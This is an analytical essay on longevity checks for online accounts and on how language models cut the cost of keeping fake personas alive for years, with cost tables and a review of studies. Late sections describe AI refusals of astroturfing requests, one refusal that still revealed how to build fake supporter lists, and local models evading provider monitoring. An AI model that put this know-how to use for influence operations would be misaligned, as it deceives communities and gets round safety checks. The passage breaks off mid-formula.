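# Generative AI and the cost of keeping fake personas alive for years

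## What an old account is taken to prove

Most social media platforms, forums and collaborative websites let people open an account without proving who they are. A support group for people with a stigmatised disease could hardly function if members had to post under their legal names. But the people who run these sites cannot see who is behind an account, or whether the same person runs forty others. A common response is to look at the account's past. Other users tend to trust an account more than a new one if it was opened years ago, has been used steadily and has always seemed to belong to the same recognisable person. Much of the software that decides who may post, vote or edit also favours such accounts.

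When people treat an account's long history as evidence that its owner is real, deceivers have a reason to fake that history. A fake persona is an invented person whom someone presents as real through one or more online accounts, and a persona network is a set of these personas run by one operator. Governments, contractors and political groups have used persona networks in influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts to shape what an audience believes or does. For a long time, every persona needed a human writer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the posts and keep track of what each persona has said, so a long history may be weaker evidence than it used to be that an account's owner is real.

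In a Sybil attack, one party gains extra influence in a system by controlling many identities that the system counts as separate, as when one person casts two hundred votes in a poll from two hundred accounts. Not every fake persona is part of a Sybil attack. An operator who spends a year befriending a journalist under a false name, for example, needs only one convincing identity. A longevity check is a rule that grants trust or rights only to accounts with a minimum age, record or standing, such as a forum's refusal to accept posts from accounts less than two weeks old.

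### Four kinds of past

"Age, record or standing" already covers several things that people often lump together, and they are not equally hard to fake.

Account age is the time since registration, whether or not anyone has used the account. A person who signed up in 2016, forgot the password and never returned has a ten-year-old account in 2026. Meta's *Community notes* page requires anyone who adds explanatory notes to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to have an account at least six months old, and a dormant account can meet that particular condition.

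An activity record differs from an account's age because somebody has to produce it. Moegirlpedia, an online encyclopedia of anime, comics and games, gives its more trusted editors extra rights after 500 edits and 90 days. According to its *Extended confirmed users* page, the 90 days start at the first edit, so even ten years without editing wouldn't count toward them.

Consistency of identity means that the account reads like one person throughout, with the same language, home town, job and habits. An account that posted in Portuguese about football for six years and then switches overnight to English posts about a Baltic election looks wrong despite its age and record. Human readers do most of this checking, informally. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper story about "Kim", who said she was 15 and corresponded for months with an online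 group of some 400 parents of premature babies. Such a group can check little except whether a member's story is consistent. After the deception came out, many parents stopped posting, and those who stayed agreed to give a coordinator information confirming that they were parents.

An account gets its standing from other users. In 2022 Twitter described a score called Rating Impact for contributors to Birdwatch, its programme of user-written notes on misleading posts. New contributors started at zero and could write notes only after reaching five, which they did by rating other people's notes and reliably picking out the helpful ones. Waiting did not raise the score. The score could also fall, and contributors whose notes repeatedly turned out unhelpful could temporarily lose the right to write them.

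Someone faking a persona can give an account age just by waiting, with almost no work, but has to work to build its record. Keeping the persona consistent takes memory and attention, and more of both as it gets older. To gain standing, the persona needs the cooperation of other people, or of other accounts that pass for other people.

### The rules and their thresholds

Birdwatch kept its account-age requirement after it became Community Notes, on the platform now called X. According to The Mobile Indian's *X Community Notes now available in India*, a contributor must have joined X at least six months ago, have no recent notice of a rule violation, and have a verified phone number that comes from a trusted carrier and isn't used by another Community Notes account. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, X's representative also described the six-month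 and phone requirements and put the number of contributors at 800,000. Each week X uses a randomised process to admit people who qualify, and they begin by rating notes. A note appears only when contributors who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful, so the age rule is the first of several defences.

Twitter's *Signing up* page, from the Birdwatch period, explains that the conditions make it "more likely that contributors are real people instead of bots or adversary actors". That is a modest and fair claim, but the six-month requirement does not stop one person from holding several accounts; only the phone number requirement does. Meta has similar conditions for its own notes. Besides meeting the six-month requirement, contributors must be at least 18 and have either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A separate Meta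 policy page, *Community Notes*, adds that the account must be in good standing.

Wikipedia grants some rights based on both an account's age and its number of edits. Anyone can edit most pages, even without logging in, but Wikipedia's user access levels page explains that accounts past certain thresholds automatically gain the right to create articles directly, move pages, upload files and edit pages protected from newcomers. The lower level, "autoconfirmed", requires an account to be more than four days old and have ten edits, according to Wikipedia's help page *Transwiki importers*. The higher level, "extended confirmed", requires 30 days and 500 edits. Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection describes articles that only accounts with this status can edit. Administrators can also grant the status manually, usually to the legitimate second account of someone who already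 has it.

*Turn autoconfirmed into a usergroup with autopromotion*, an old request on the site's software tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, records a stricter version of the lower threshold for people who connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. They needed 90 days and 100 edits, so the site required a longer history from accounts when it could learn less about their connections.

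Reddit has no single threshold for taking part, because volunteer moderators set the terms of entry for each of its thousands of communities. Many use karma, a score that grows when other users vote for someone's posts and comments, so it reflects both activity and standing. According to Reddit's help pages, some communities require a certain amount of karma before newcomers can post, to limit spam. Moderators can enforce such limits with a tool called AutoModerator, which can remove submissions from accounts that fall short of, say, 15 days of age and 6 points of karma, and post a comment explaining why.

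Reddit has been moving away from these limits for some time. When it introduced its Reputation Filter, it recommended the filter to moderators as a "more nuanced" substitute for karma and age thresholds. In August 2026, it listed both thresholds among the "invisible barriers" that new users run into, and said it planned to rely on them less and let an AI-powered moderator judge posts (Stuff, 2026). Reddit's complaint was that the thresholds keep out honest newcomers. It did not say that attackers had learned to pass them, although that could also be true.

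None of these formal rules requires more than six months. When people talk about trusting "old" accounts, they often mean accounts that are years old, but that trust depends mostly on other users' judgment and on whatever scores platforms compute privately.

### Why one person can be many

The theory behind longevity checks predates today's social media. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, Douceur asked whether a computer on a network can establish that two strangers are separate entities. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many machines keep copies of one another's files or repeat one another's calculations as a safeguard, which fails if a single machine is behind all the copies.

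Douceur separates an entity (the machine, or the person at it) from an identity (the name it presents to others). He observes that earlier research had dealt mostly with whether identities persist and resist forgery, and less with whether they are distinct. People also confuse persistence with distinctness on social platforms. A longevity check measures persistence, but they read the result as evidence of distinctness, even though one owner can keep forty accounts for ten years.

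Without a trusted authority, a stranger can directly prove itself separate from another only by doing something that a single entity could not do alone, such as solving a demanding computational puzzle at the same moment as the other. Douceur shows in four short proofs how little this achieves:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant. An attacker with ρ times the weakest participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ participants.
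- If the checks happen at different times, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities. It does the work for one, frees its resources and starts on the next.
- If the system accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q attackers acting together can vouch for as many inventions as they like.
- Vouching also fails when honest participants do their checking at different times. An attacker with minimal resources can then win over one group of q after another, each under a new name. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that yields 100 identities.

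These results can be avoided only if everybody has nearly equal resources, all identities pass their checks at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants in the system. Douceur considers this unrealistic at large scale.

For accounts run by people, the result about timing probably matters most. Account age is a very weak test in Douceur's sense, because waiting does not use anything up. A hundred accounts registered on the same day all turn six months old on the same day, and the operator waits no longer than for one account. Building an activity record takes labour, but sites check accounts at different times, so one worker can build up one account on Monday and another on Tuesday. Douceur mentions a partial remedy for storage, in which the checker gives each identity a large block of data to hold and asks for pieces of it at intervals, so the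 attacker can never free the space for other uses. The nearest equivalent on a social platform would be an expectation that accounts stay active, since the operator would then have to maintain every persona at once. The recurring cost of keeping a persona active and believable is its upkeep.

X and Reddit only partly fill the role of the central authority that Douceur's systems lack. Each company controls its list of accounts but does not know who holds them, so it cannot certify the holders' identities. *The Sybil Attack* leaves the same gap. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, trusted certification is the only approach with the potential to eliminate such attacks completely, yet Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity receives only one identity. In practice, sites rely on something that another organization issues in limited supply. Douceur's example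 is a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended implicitly on the bodies that assign those addresses. He warned that an unrelated change in how those bodies work could undo the protection. X's phone requirement depends on telephone carriers in the same way.

Douceur opens with a line from Judith Donath, who wrote that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". If no authority limits the number, only time and energy do, so the question is how much of them a site can make an attacker spend.

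### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick deal with this cost, although they start from a different abuse, in which a person behaves badly, drops the name and returns under a new one. The newspaper story about Kim also described a woman who falsely told a support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After the members found her out, she turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard from claiming to be dying of AIDS.

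In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good, and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

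Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because players punish whoever cheated in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. This stops working if new names are free, because cheaters re-register and the other players, who are kind to newcomers, cooperate with them again.

A convention in which newcomers pay dues does work. Newcomers cooperate, and veterans who meet them sometimes cheat and keep the proceeds. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 immediately but then has to come back as a newcomer. In a round where veterans collect dues, the returning player loses 2 on meeting a veteran, who cheats instead of cooperating, and 1 on meeting another newcomer, whom the player could otherwise have exploited. Veterans need to collect dues just often enough for the expected loss to cancel the gain. If a tenth of the players leave each round and we ignore accidental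 mistakes, this means roughly 0.9 × 1.9 × q = 1, where q is the share of rounds in which newcomers pay dues, so q is about 58 percent.

The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in the same example. Each player loses roughly half a unit over an average stay of ten rounds, which seems tolerable. The paper's main theorem is that no other scheme does noticeably better, as long as the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Cleverer schemes exist, such as distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody misbehaved, but in a large population somebody misbehaves in nearly every round. A community that lets people change names freely therefore has to accept some distrust of newcomers, however well-meaning its members are.

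Friedman and Resnick found dues of this sort already in use. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and new buyers might have to wait for their cheque to clear before the seller posted the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, a trader without a reputation had to send his card first and trust the other to reciprocate.

In these cases the veteran gains at least part of what the newcomer gives up. A longevity check is a less efficient kind of dues, because no one benefits from the six months that a would-be contributor spends waiting. The paper makes a similar criticism of slow-start schemes, in which newcomers deal only in small stakes until they have built a reputation, and calls time-consuming registration plainly wasteful. It is hard to say how many honest people such barriers turn away. *Newcomers and Hazing*, a set of course notes from 2026, reports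 that 60 percent of people who register on Wikipedia never edit again after their first 24 hours. Most of them have left before the four-day threshold could have given them any new access, so the figure is better evidence of how easily newcomers lose interest than of the effect of any rule.

### When dues deter a cheat

Requiring more effort per account does not necessarily keep out more cheats. Suppose a check takes everybody ten hours per account. An honest newcomer who expects to get twenty hours' worth of value from the site will complete it, and so will an operator of fake accounts who expects a hundred hours' worth. Raising the requirement to thirty hours drives away the newcomer but not the operator. A requirement that is equally hard for both excludes only those who value an account least, and there is no reason to think these will be the cheats. When cheats have more to gain, a check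 can separate them from honest users only if it takes cheats more effort.

Friedman and Resnick reach much the same result for entry fees. In their example, a fee burdens wealthy players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating brings a gain of 1, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter the wealthy, but a poor player's whole stay in the system is worth at most 10. More generally, they conclude that the best available fee will often exclude some players and still fail to deter the richest from cheating. They prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. This avoids the problem of wealth, but whoever issues the pseudonym must be able to tell people apart, so it still requires the authority that Douceur found indispensable.

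In the dues model, habitual cheats are worse off than honest players because they pay dues after every offence. Honest players pay at the start, and again only if they slip up or lose their name by accident. This argument is persuasive as long as other people notice the offence and hold it against the name. A persona that nobody recognises as fake pays its dues once, like everyone else. The model also assumes that each player uses one name at a time, so it doesn't directly address an operator who pays dues on a hundred names at once and keeps them all. In *SybilGuard*, which proposes a defence against Sybil attacks, Yu et al. (2008) make a related objection to relying on past behaviour. False identities can behave well at first and attack later, and the damage typically exceeds whatever they contributed before the attack. Their example is a machine that faithfully stores another user's backup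 and then throws it away.

Dues might also burden a cheat more because an honest user does the required work anyway, and this has probably accounted for much of their effect in practice. Someone who enjoys correcting articles about railways will reach 500 edits on Wikipedia without thinking about the threshold. An operator with 100 personas needs 50,000 edits and wants them only to meet the threshold. If each edit took three minutes, that would be 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person, before any persona had done anything useful for its owner. Account age alone creates no such difference, since the railway enthusiast and the operator both simply wait.

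The difference therefore depended largely on wages. An honest user produced a record through ordinary use, while an attacker had to pay somebody to produce one that looked the same. The remaining question is what a long, consistent record still shows about the person behind an account once that work becomes nearly free.

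## Pricing a persona that must last for years

Most estimates of the cost of fake accounts cover creating them or writing their posts. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, priced the posts but not the maintenance of the accounts, while noting that some operations may spend more on maintenance than on writing. This omission matters a great deal for personas that have to last. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, point out that if an identity costs K to create and is kept for T periods, its creation cost is only K/T per period. For an account that costs 50 cents to open and lasts two years, that is about two cents a month. The remaining cost is upkeep, plus whatever the operator spent on other personas that didn't last.

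### From personas started to personas left

The calculation that follows is original arithmetic on assumed inputs. Nobody has measured the totals, and they are useful mainly for showing which costs matter. It needs four quantities:

- s, the setup cost of registering and verifying one persona
- u, the monthly upkeep of one persona
- h, the removal rate, which is the chance each month that the platform suspends the persona or somebody exposes it
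- T, the required age in months

Suppose an operator starts 1,000 personas and loses 5 percent of those remaining each month. After one month 950 are left, after two months about 902, and after 24 months about 292. If the monthly loss rate is h, the share that survives T months is (1 − h)^T.

The operator pays upkeep at the start of each month, and only for personas that still exist. Every persona gets a first month, a share 1 − h of them get a second, a share (1 − h)² get a third, and so on for T months. Those shares add up to (1 − (1 − h)^T)/h, which is about 14.2 months in the example. Spending per persona started is therefore

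s + u(1 − (1 − h)^T)/h.

The cost per surviving persona is total spending on all personas started, divided by the number still usable at the required age. It equals the expression above divided by (1 − h)^T.

With a 5 percent monthly removal rate and a required age of 24 months, each surviving persona costs 3.4 times the setup cost plus 48.5 months of upkeep. The survivor itself accounts for 24 of those months. The other 24.5, more than half of the upkeep, go to personas that are removed before they reach 24 months.

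### Two years, with and without a human writer

Only the setup cost, s, is based on a current market price. The University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track the cost of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. The index puts the typical price of one text-message verification at around 50 cents, the value used for s here, though prices vary widely by country, platform and demand.

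An upkeep budget of $40 a month pays for about 90 human-written posts at Musser's average of 44 cents each. About as many posts from a language model cost $1, at roughly a cent each. Musser's rough estimates for human writers, based on reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms, range from 6 cents to $1.91 a post, so the same 90 posts could cost anywhere from $5 to $170. The cost per surviving persona is almost proportional to upkeep, so a reader who prefers another figure can scale the results to match.

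The table gives the cost per surviving persona after 24 months. Its last two rows add $3 a month for phone numbers and internet connections.

| Monthly upkeep | 5% removed each month | 20% removed each month |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (human writing) | $1,940 | $42,300 |
| $1 (language model) | $50 | $1,160 |
| $43 (human writing, phone and connection) | $2,090 | $45,400 |
| $4 (language model, phone and connection) | $196 | $4,320 |

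When 5 percent of personas are removed each month, a language model makes the writing for a two-year persona about 39 times cheaper. That saving depends on the removal rate staying at 5 percent. At 20 percent a month, the operator has to start about 212 personas to end up with one that lasts two years. At roughly 22 percent, the writing for a two-year persona would cost as much with a language model as it did with human writers at 5 percent.

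At 5 percent, the 50-cent setup cost adds only $1.71 to the cost of each survivor. At 20 percent it adds about $106, nearly a tenth of the $1,160 total, because the operator pays it 212 times for each survivor.

The $3 for phone numbers and connections is a guess, but some cost of this kind is hard to avoid. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a research system that uses language models to run personas and study online scammers, and even that system gave each persona its own phone number, email address and internet connection. Language models don't make any of these cheaper. Including them narrows the cost gap between human and model writing from about 39-fold to about 11-fold. They make up roughly three quarters of the $196, so a surviving persona would still cost about $147 if language models were free.

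An operator might save some of this cost by using one resource for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of sharing on sites that demand a resource for each account. Its example uses prices from 2013 and 2014 for Google accounts that required phone verification. A verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card 14 to 42 cents, and the paper assumes that one card could verify five accounts. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with a separate code for each, but $2.02 to $5.38 with shared cards. Assuming one code per account would therefore have overestimated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

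If five personas could share the $3 in the same way, each one's share would be 60 cents a month, and the cost per survivor would fall from $196 to about $79. But the platform could use the shared number to link the five accounts, so the removal rate might not stay at 5 percent. The saving depends on the platform not noticing the link, or not acting on it.

Lasting two years is also much harder than meeting the formal rules described earlier, none of which requires more than six months. With T set to 6, removal at 5 percent and upkeep of $4, each surviving persona costs about $30. Extending T to 24 makes the cost more than six times as high.

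### What waiting costs

So far the calculation has treated time only as a number of monthly bills. But an operator who needs two-year-old personas for an election in November 2028 has to register them by November 2026, and no amount of money or computing power will let someone who starts in 2027 catch up. (Buying accounts that somebody else has aged is a way round this, with problems of its own.)

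Waiting for accounts to age is close to a fixed cost, because an operator can age the whole stock at once, but upkeep adds a cost for each persona.

Maleki and colleagues' *Beyond Identity Creation* defines a defence's cost as bilinear if keeping N identities active for T periods costs an attacker at least N × T/A. The unit of cost is what an honest participant spends to stay active for one period, and A measures how much more cheaply an attacker can do the same. If A is 1, keeping a thousand identities active for 24 months costs at least as much as 24,000 months of honest participation.

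They contrast this with a price per identity plus a fixed fee per period. Both parts of the total grow, but the average cost per identity per period approaches zero as the attacker adds identities and keeps them longer. Waiting for personas to meet an age requirement is close to this second case. Suppose a small planning team costs $10,000 a month while the personas mature. Over two years that is $240,000, or $2,400 for each of 100 surviving personas and $24 for each of 10,000. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026), a self-published proposal for measuring how well identity checks resist fakes, includes the same effect in its formula. The price of a forged identity is the cost of making one more, plus the attacker's fixed costs and profit divided by the number of identities.

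A recurring charge can fail to be bilinear, meaning proportional to both the number of identities and the number of periods, if attackers can carry a payment over from earlier periods or share it among identities. A bilinear charge can still be negligible if A, the ratio of an honest user's cost to an attacker's, is huge. The paper's example is a signed "heartbeat" message, which every identity must send in every period but which one laptop core can produce for about 80,000 identities within two seconds. Phone numbers can be both carried over and shared. Posts are harder to reuse in either way because each persona needs new text every month. But if an honest user's writing is worth $40 a month and an attacker gets the equivalent for $1, A for that part of upkeep has risen from about 1 to 40.

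Waiting has other costs, which the formula leaves out.

Foresight is probably the largest of them. The operator has to guess, years ahead, which platform, language and cause will matter. If only one prepared persona in five suits the job, each useful one costs $980 instead of $196, and the operator can't easily convert the other four without spoiling their consistency. Language models don't shorten the wait, but their cheaper upkeep lets the operator make more guesses. Having 100 two-year-old personas ready for each of 20 combinations of language and cause would cost about $4.2 million with human writers and about $390,000 with language models, on the 5 percent assumption.

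Tied-up capital adds less to the cost. The operator spends most of the money early, while many of the personas are still alive, and on average about 15 months before the survivors are ready. At 10 percent interest a year, that raises the cost from $196 to roughly $221.

Staff turnover is harder to price. If writers stay for a year on average, a persona kept for two years will pass to a new writer about twice, and each new writer has to learn what earlier ones said about the persona's job, family and opinions. An operator who relies on language models still needs somebody who remembers why the personas exist and will want to use them when the time comes. A new manager or budget can end the project in month 20, after most of the money has been spent.

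Platforms can also tighten or loosen their rules in the meantime. *Identity Amortization* recounts that prices for phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent while sellers made heavy use of free internet phone numbers, then recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers that abusers used most. Maleki and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish what moved the prices, though the timing fits the change in Google's treatment of those providers. Anyone who had planned around free numbers would have lost the advantage. Reddit, by contrast, plans to rely less on karma and age thresholds, so someone who spent two years building accounts to pass them may find that new accounts can get in too.

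### Who can afford to wait

Whether a longevity check deters an attacker also depends on what the attacker wants. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, by Margolin and Levine, assigns a critical value to each combination of system and attacker's objective. An attack is profitable only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds that critical value. The price of a two-year-old persona is relevant to this comparison only if the attacker can wait that long.

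A state agency with long-term needs can most easily wait for personas to age. It knows that it will still care about its neighbours' elections and its own reputation in five years, so it can predict its needs fairly easily. It also has to wait only for the first batch, since more personas mature every month after that. Suppose it wants 1,000 personas more than two years old at all times, and loses 5 percent of all its personas each month. It must start about 171 personas a month and maintain about 3,400 in all, most of them still too young to use. If upkeep is $43 per persona per month, this costs about $1.77 million a year. At $4, it costs about $165,000.

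Musser cites a press estimate that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, had a budget of $10 million and 600 staff in 2014. Using human writers to maintain the personas would have taken less than a fifth of that budget, so an agency of that size could already afford to keep personas going for years before language models existed. Language models let it run more personas for the same money, or the same number with far fewer people who might talk to a reporter.

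A firm that sells influence to successive clients knows much less about its future needs, since the next client might bring a different country and language, but it can reuse personas. The best-documented example is Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors. In 2022, undercover reporters recorded the group while posing as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an African election. According to *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the group claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns. It quoted a going rate of €15 million but would take at least €6 million for this job, which had only two months to run. Its leader has denied any wrongdoing.

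The personas seem to have been a small part of that price. The European Conservative reports that the leader thought about 1,000 would be enough, half of them new and half already in use locally. If the 500 older ones had each been two years old, which is a guess, they would have cost about $1 million with human writing and $98,000 with language models. Either amount is well within a €6 million fee that also had to cover hacking and other services. But if 20 percent of personas disappeared each month, the same 500 would have cost $23 million with human writing and about $2.2 million with language models. A firm like this therefore gains most from language models where platforms remove accounts quickly.

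The group may never have paid close to $40 a month per persona. One member boasted that one operator could handle 300 profiles. If that operator earned $3,000 a month, the labour would come to $10 a month per profile. The boast was part of a sales pitch, and the profiles' histories included trite comments on celebrity videos, which take less work than 90 original posts. But it suggests that automation had already cut the cost of a shallow history before today's language models, and that the 39-fold saving applies to personas that need a person's attention.

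Reusing a persona also raises the risk of exposure. The reporters connected more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns run with the group's software. A persona used for several clients gives investigators more history to compare, and if someone ties it to one campaign, the others become easier to find.

The opportunist wants one result next month and has no use for a persona that takes years to mature. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, may have found traces of such people around the 2022 French presidential election. The number of new accounts that Twitter later suspended peaked a few days before each of the two rounds of voting. Half of the suspended new accounts in their data had lasted no more than a day.

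Most new accounts did better than that. People created about 80,600 accounts during the six-week collection period and used them to post about the election. By late May, Twitter had suspended fewer than 9 percent of them. Most presumably belonged to honest users, so this rate doesn't measure a fake account's odds of suspension. But it suggests that a new account could often last long enough to be useful for a week or two, wherever the site let new accounts take part.

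A six-month rule almost completely shuts out an attacker in a hurry, however rich the attacker is and however cheap the writing. The same rule costs the state agency about $30 per persona. The cost per surviving persona is therefore a poor measure of how well longevity checks work against attackers in a hurry, and the checks may do more good against them than against attackers who plan ahead.

### Where the formula goes wrong

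The formula assumes a constant removal rate. Pierri and colleagues found that Twitter suspended new accounts significantly sooner than old ones, whether the accounts posted a little or a lot. They could follow accounts for only a few months, so their data miss slow removals, but the pattern is plausible and would make long-lived personas cheaper than the table implies. If 29 percent of personas still survive to 24 months, as in the 5 percent case, but all the losses come at the end of the first month, the operator spends little on upkeep for personas that won't last, and a survivor costs about $107 instead of $196. If all the losses come just before month 24, a survivor costs about $330.

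Age doesn't make an account safe from suspension. Pierri and colleagues cite an earlier study of over two million suspended Twitter accounts, most of them engaged in political and marketing campaigns. In that study, more than 60 percent of the accounts had been active for over two years before Twitter suspended them. An operator whose persona reaches the required age may still lose it before using it.

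A more serious problem is the assumption that personas disappear independently. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that about 40 percent of the bots were gone by February 2023, whether they had taken part in one detected attack or more than twenty. The paper suggests that Twitter purged them in bulk at certain times. Correlated removal, the loss of many personas at once, typically happens because they share a link that the platform can detect.

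Correlated losses need not change the average cost, but they make the outcome less predictable. If personas are lost independently at 5 percent a month, an operator who starts with 342 will have about 100 after two years, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all 342 can only be lost together, at the same monthly risk, the operator has a 71 percent chance of having none after two years and a 29 percent chance of still having them all. An agency with several unrelated networks can tolerate that risk, but a firm that has promised a client 500 personas by a certain date might not survive the loss.

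The formula also holds upkeep constant, although a persona's past gets longer and harder to stay consistent with. It ignores reach too, counting a persona as a survivor if the account still exists at the required age, even if nobody has ever replied to it. The price is therefore $196 whether the account has four followers or a whole forum has come to trust its advice. *Identity Amortization* makes a related distinction between systems that count identities, such as a poll with one vote per account, and systems where influence depends on some other resource. A thousand ignored accounts are worth a thousand votes in a poll but may be worth almost nothing in a conversation.

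## How language models cut the cost of upkeep

The earlier table compared a human writer at $40 a month with a language model doing the same job at $1. Typing the posts is a small part of that job. It first requires reading the community closely enough to know what its members are arguing about and which jokes have gone stale. It also requires keeping track of what the persona has said, such as a mention in March of two sons and a bad landlord. If the operator doesn't speak the community's language, the job includes translating in both directions. The account also needs an occasional picture and believable posting times, because few people comment at exactly nine o'clock every day.

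Scheduling software could already time the posts, and language models take over most of the reading, writing and translating. A bilingual writer used to cost extra, but a model costs about the same in any language. Its quality varies by language, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI company's test report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Image generators can supply pictures, but showing the same invented face, kitchen and dog for years, a little older each time, is harder than making one good portrait.

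A language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. For every post, the operator's software has to send it a description of the persona, the discussion the persona is joining and some notes on what the persona has said before. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

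### A year of posts

A persona that posts five times a day makes 1,825 posts a year. If the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 100 for each post, it reads about 5.5 million tokens a year and writes about 0.18 million. At one list price from September 2026, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the reading costs $10.95 and the writing $1.83, or about $13 in all. A person who earns $5 an hour and spends three minutes on each post would work about 91 hours and cost about $456.

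That is a 36-fold difference. The monthly cost is $38 for the person and $1.06 for the model, close to the earlier figures of $40 and $1, which were based on Musser's 2023 estimates of the cost per post. Prices and models have changed a great deal since then, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the earlier table was roughly right.

The comparison probably understates the cost of a human writer. The model reads 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 words, for each post. Most people need at least nine minutes to read that much, so someone who finishes a post in three minutes has skimmed the thread or skipped it. A writer who read as much as the model would need about 12 minutes a post and cost $1,825 a year. Reading would take up three quarters of that writer's time, and it accounts for 86 percent of the model's bill. For a persona that has to fit into a community, the savings on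 reading may matter more than the savings on writing.

The $13 leaves out several costs, though, some of them larger than the $13 itself. The table adds them one at a time to the basic cost. All the added quantities are assumptions.

| One persona for one year, five posts a day | Cost |
|---|---|
| Person, three minutes a post | $456 |
| Model, basic case | $13 |
| Model, plus a 2,000-token profile read before each post | $20 |
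| Model, plus 1,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning per post | $31 |
| Model, plus a person checking for ten minutes a week | $56 |
| Model, plus ten automated checks of every post | $144 |

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it as written text. The estimate for the ten automated checks assumes that a model rereads the whole thread and writes 100 tokens about the draft each time. Even with these checks, all the model's reading and writing costs less than a third as much as ten minutes of a person's attention each week. Once a model does the writing, the cost of upkeep depends mainly on how much supervision the persona still needs.

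A cheaper model would therefore save little. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no price per token if the operator owns the computer. Suppose a $3,000 machine lasts three years, takes 30 seconds to write each post and draws 400 watts. Running around the clock, it could write for 576 personas for less than $3 a year each in hardware and electricity. With only 20 personas, the same machine would cost about $50 a year per persona, more than the hosted model. In either case, the $36 a year assumed earlier for a phone number and an internet connection stays the same.

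### Personas on an ordinary computer

For operators, privacy is a better reason than price to run a model themselves, because a company that hosts a model can see what customers do with it. Anthropic, for example, bans customers from using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns and uses automated classifiers to help enforce the ban, according to its *election safeguards update*.

The models also refuse some requests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that when testers asked Claude Opus 5 to draft tweets about a debate in the voices of several fictional people, it declined on the grounds that the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing, or faked grassroots support. A refusal can still give away useful information. Anthropic found that when a tester repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities, it kept declining, but one of its refusals described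 how to put such a list together.

Refusals work best on requests that look like abuse, and most requests for persona upkeep don't. A request for a comment about pruning roses looks the same whether it comes from a gardener or from an operator who will want a political comment from the same account in 18 months. A provider is more likely to notice one customer requesting comments for 300 gardener personas. An operator who runs a model locally doesn't face refusals or monitoring by a provider.

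Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough for ordinary hardware can maintain a political persona. The study covered four models, three with 24 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and one that runs inside a web browser. Olejnik wrote eight short persona descriptions, each giving a political position, a communication style, a tone and an instruction such as "agree" or "be sceptical". One persona was a moderate with an empathetic style and a motivational tone, and another was an aggressive, sarcastic figure on the far right.

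The material came from 180 discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Four models, each writing as eight different personas, replied to every discussion under two conditions. In one, the model answered the original post. In the other, it answered the comment that had changed the poster's mind, so it had an argument to rebut. This produced 11,520 replies, with a target length of about 300 characters. One of the four models then scored every reply, including its own, from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance. The average of the three scores was the reply's "persona fidelity".

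Average fidelity for the four models ranged from 4.05 to 4.39 when the judge saw only the persona description and the reply. The choice of model explained at most about 5 percent of the variation in either fidelity or a separate ideology score. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. On this evidence, an operator doesn't need a leading company's model to produce short political comments that match a description.

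The persona's design mattered more. Olejnik had the judge score every reply a second time with the surrounding discussion included. The moderate, empathetic persona gained 0.23 points when it answered an original post. A right-wing persona meant to be both empathetic and sarcastic lost 0.59. Personas with conflicting traits seem to do worse in conversation, where other users encounter them. Real people often have such mixed traits, so this may be a problem for operators who want convincing characters.

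Arguments also made the political personas more extreme. Depending on the model, 42–64 percent of replies from the far-left and far-right personas counted as extreme, rising to 69–85 percent when they had a comment to rebut. An operator might want that during a campaign, but during warm-up, the period of harmless activity before a persona is put to use, it could quickly ruin a year's work.

Olejnik also concludes that personas at the political extremes are more consistent than moderates, and so easier to automate. The study's numbers don't support this very well. The ideology score is

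0.6 × adherence + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × marker,

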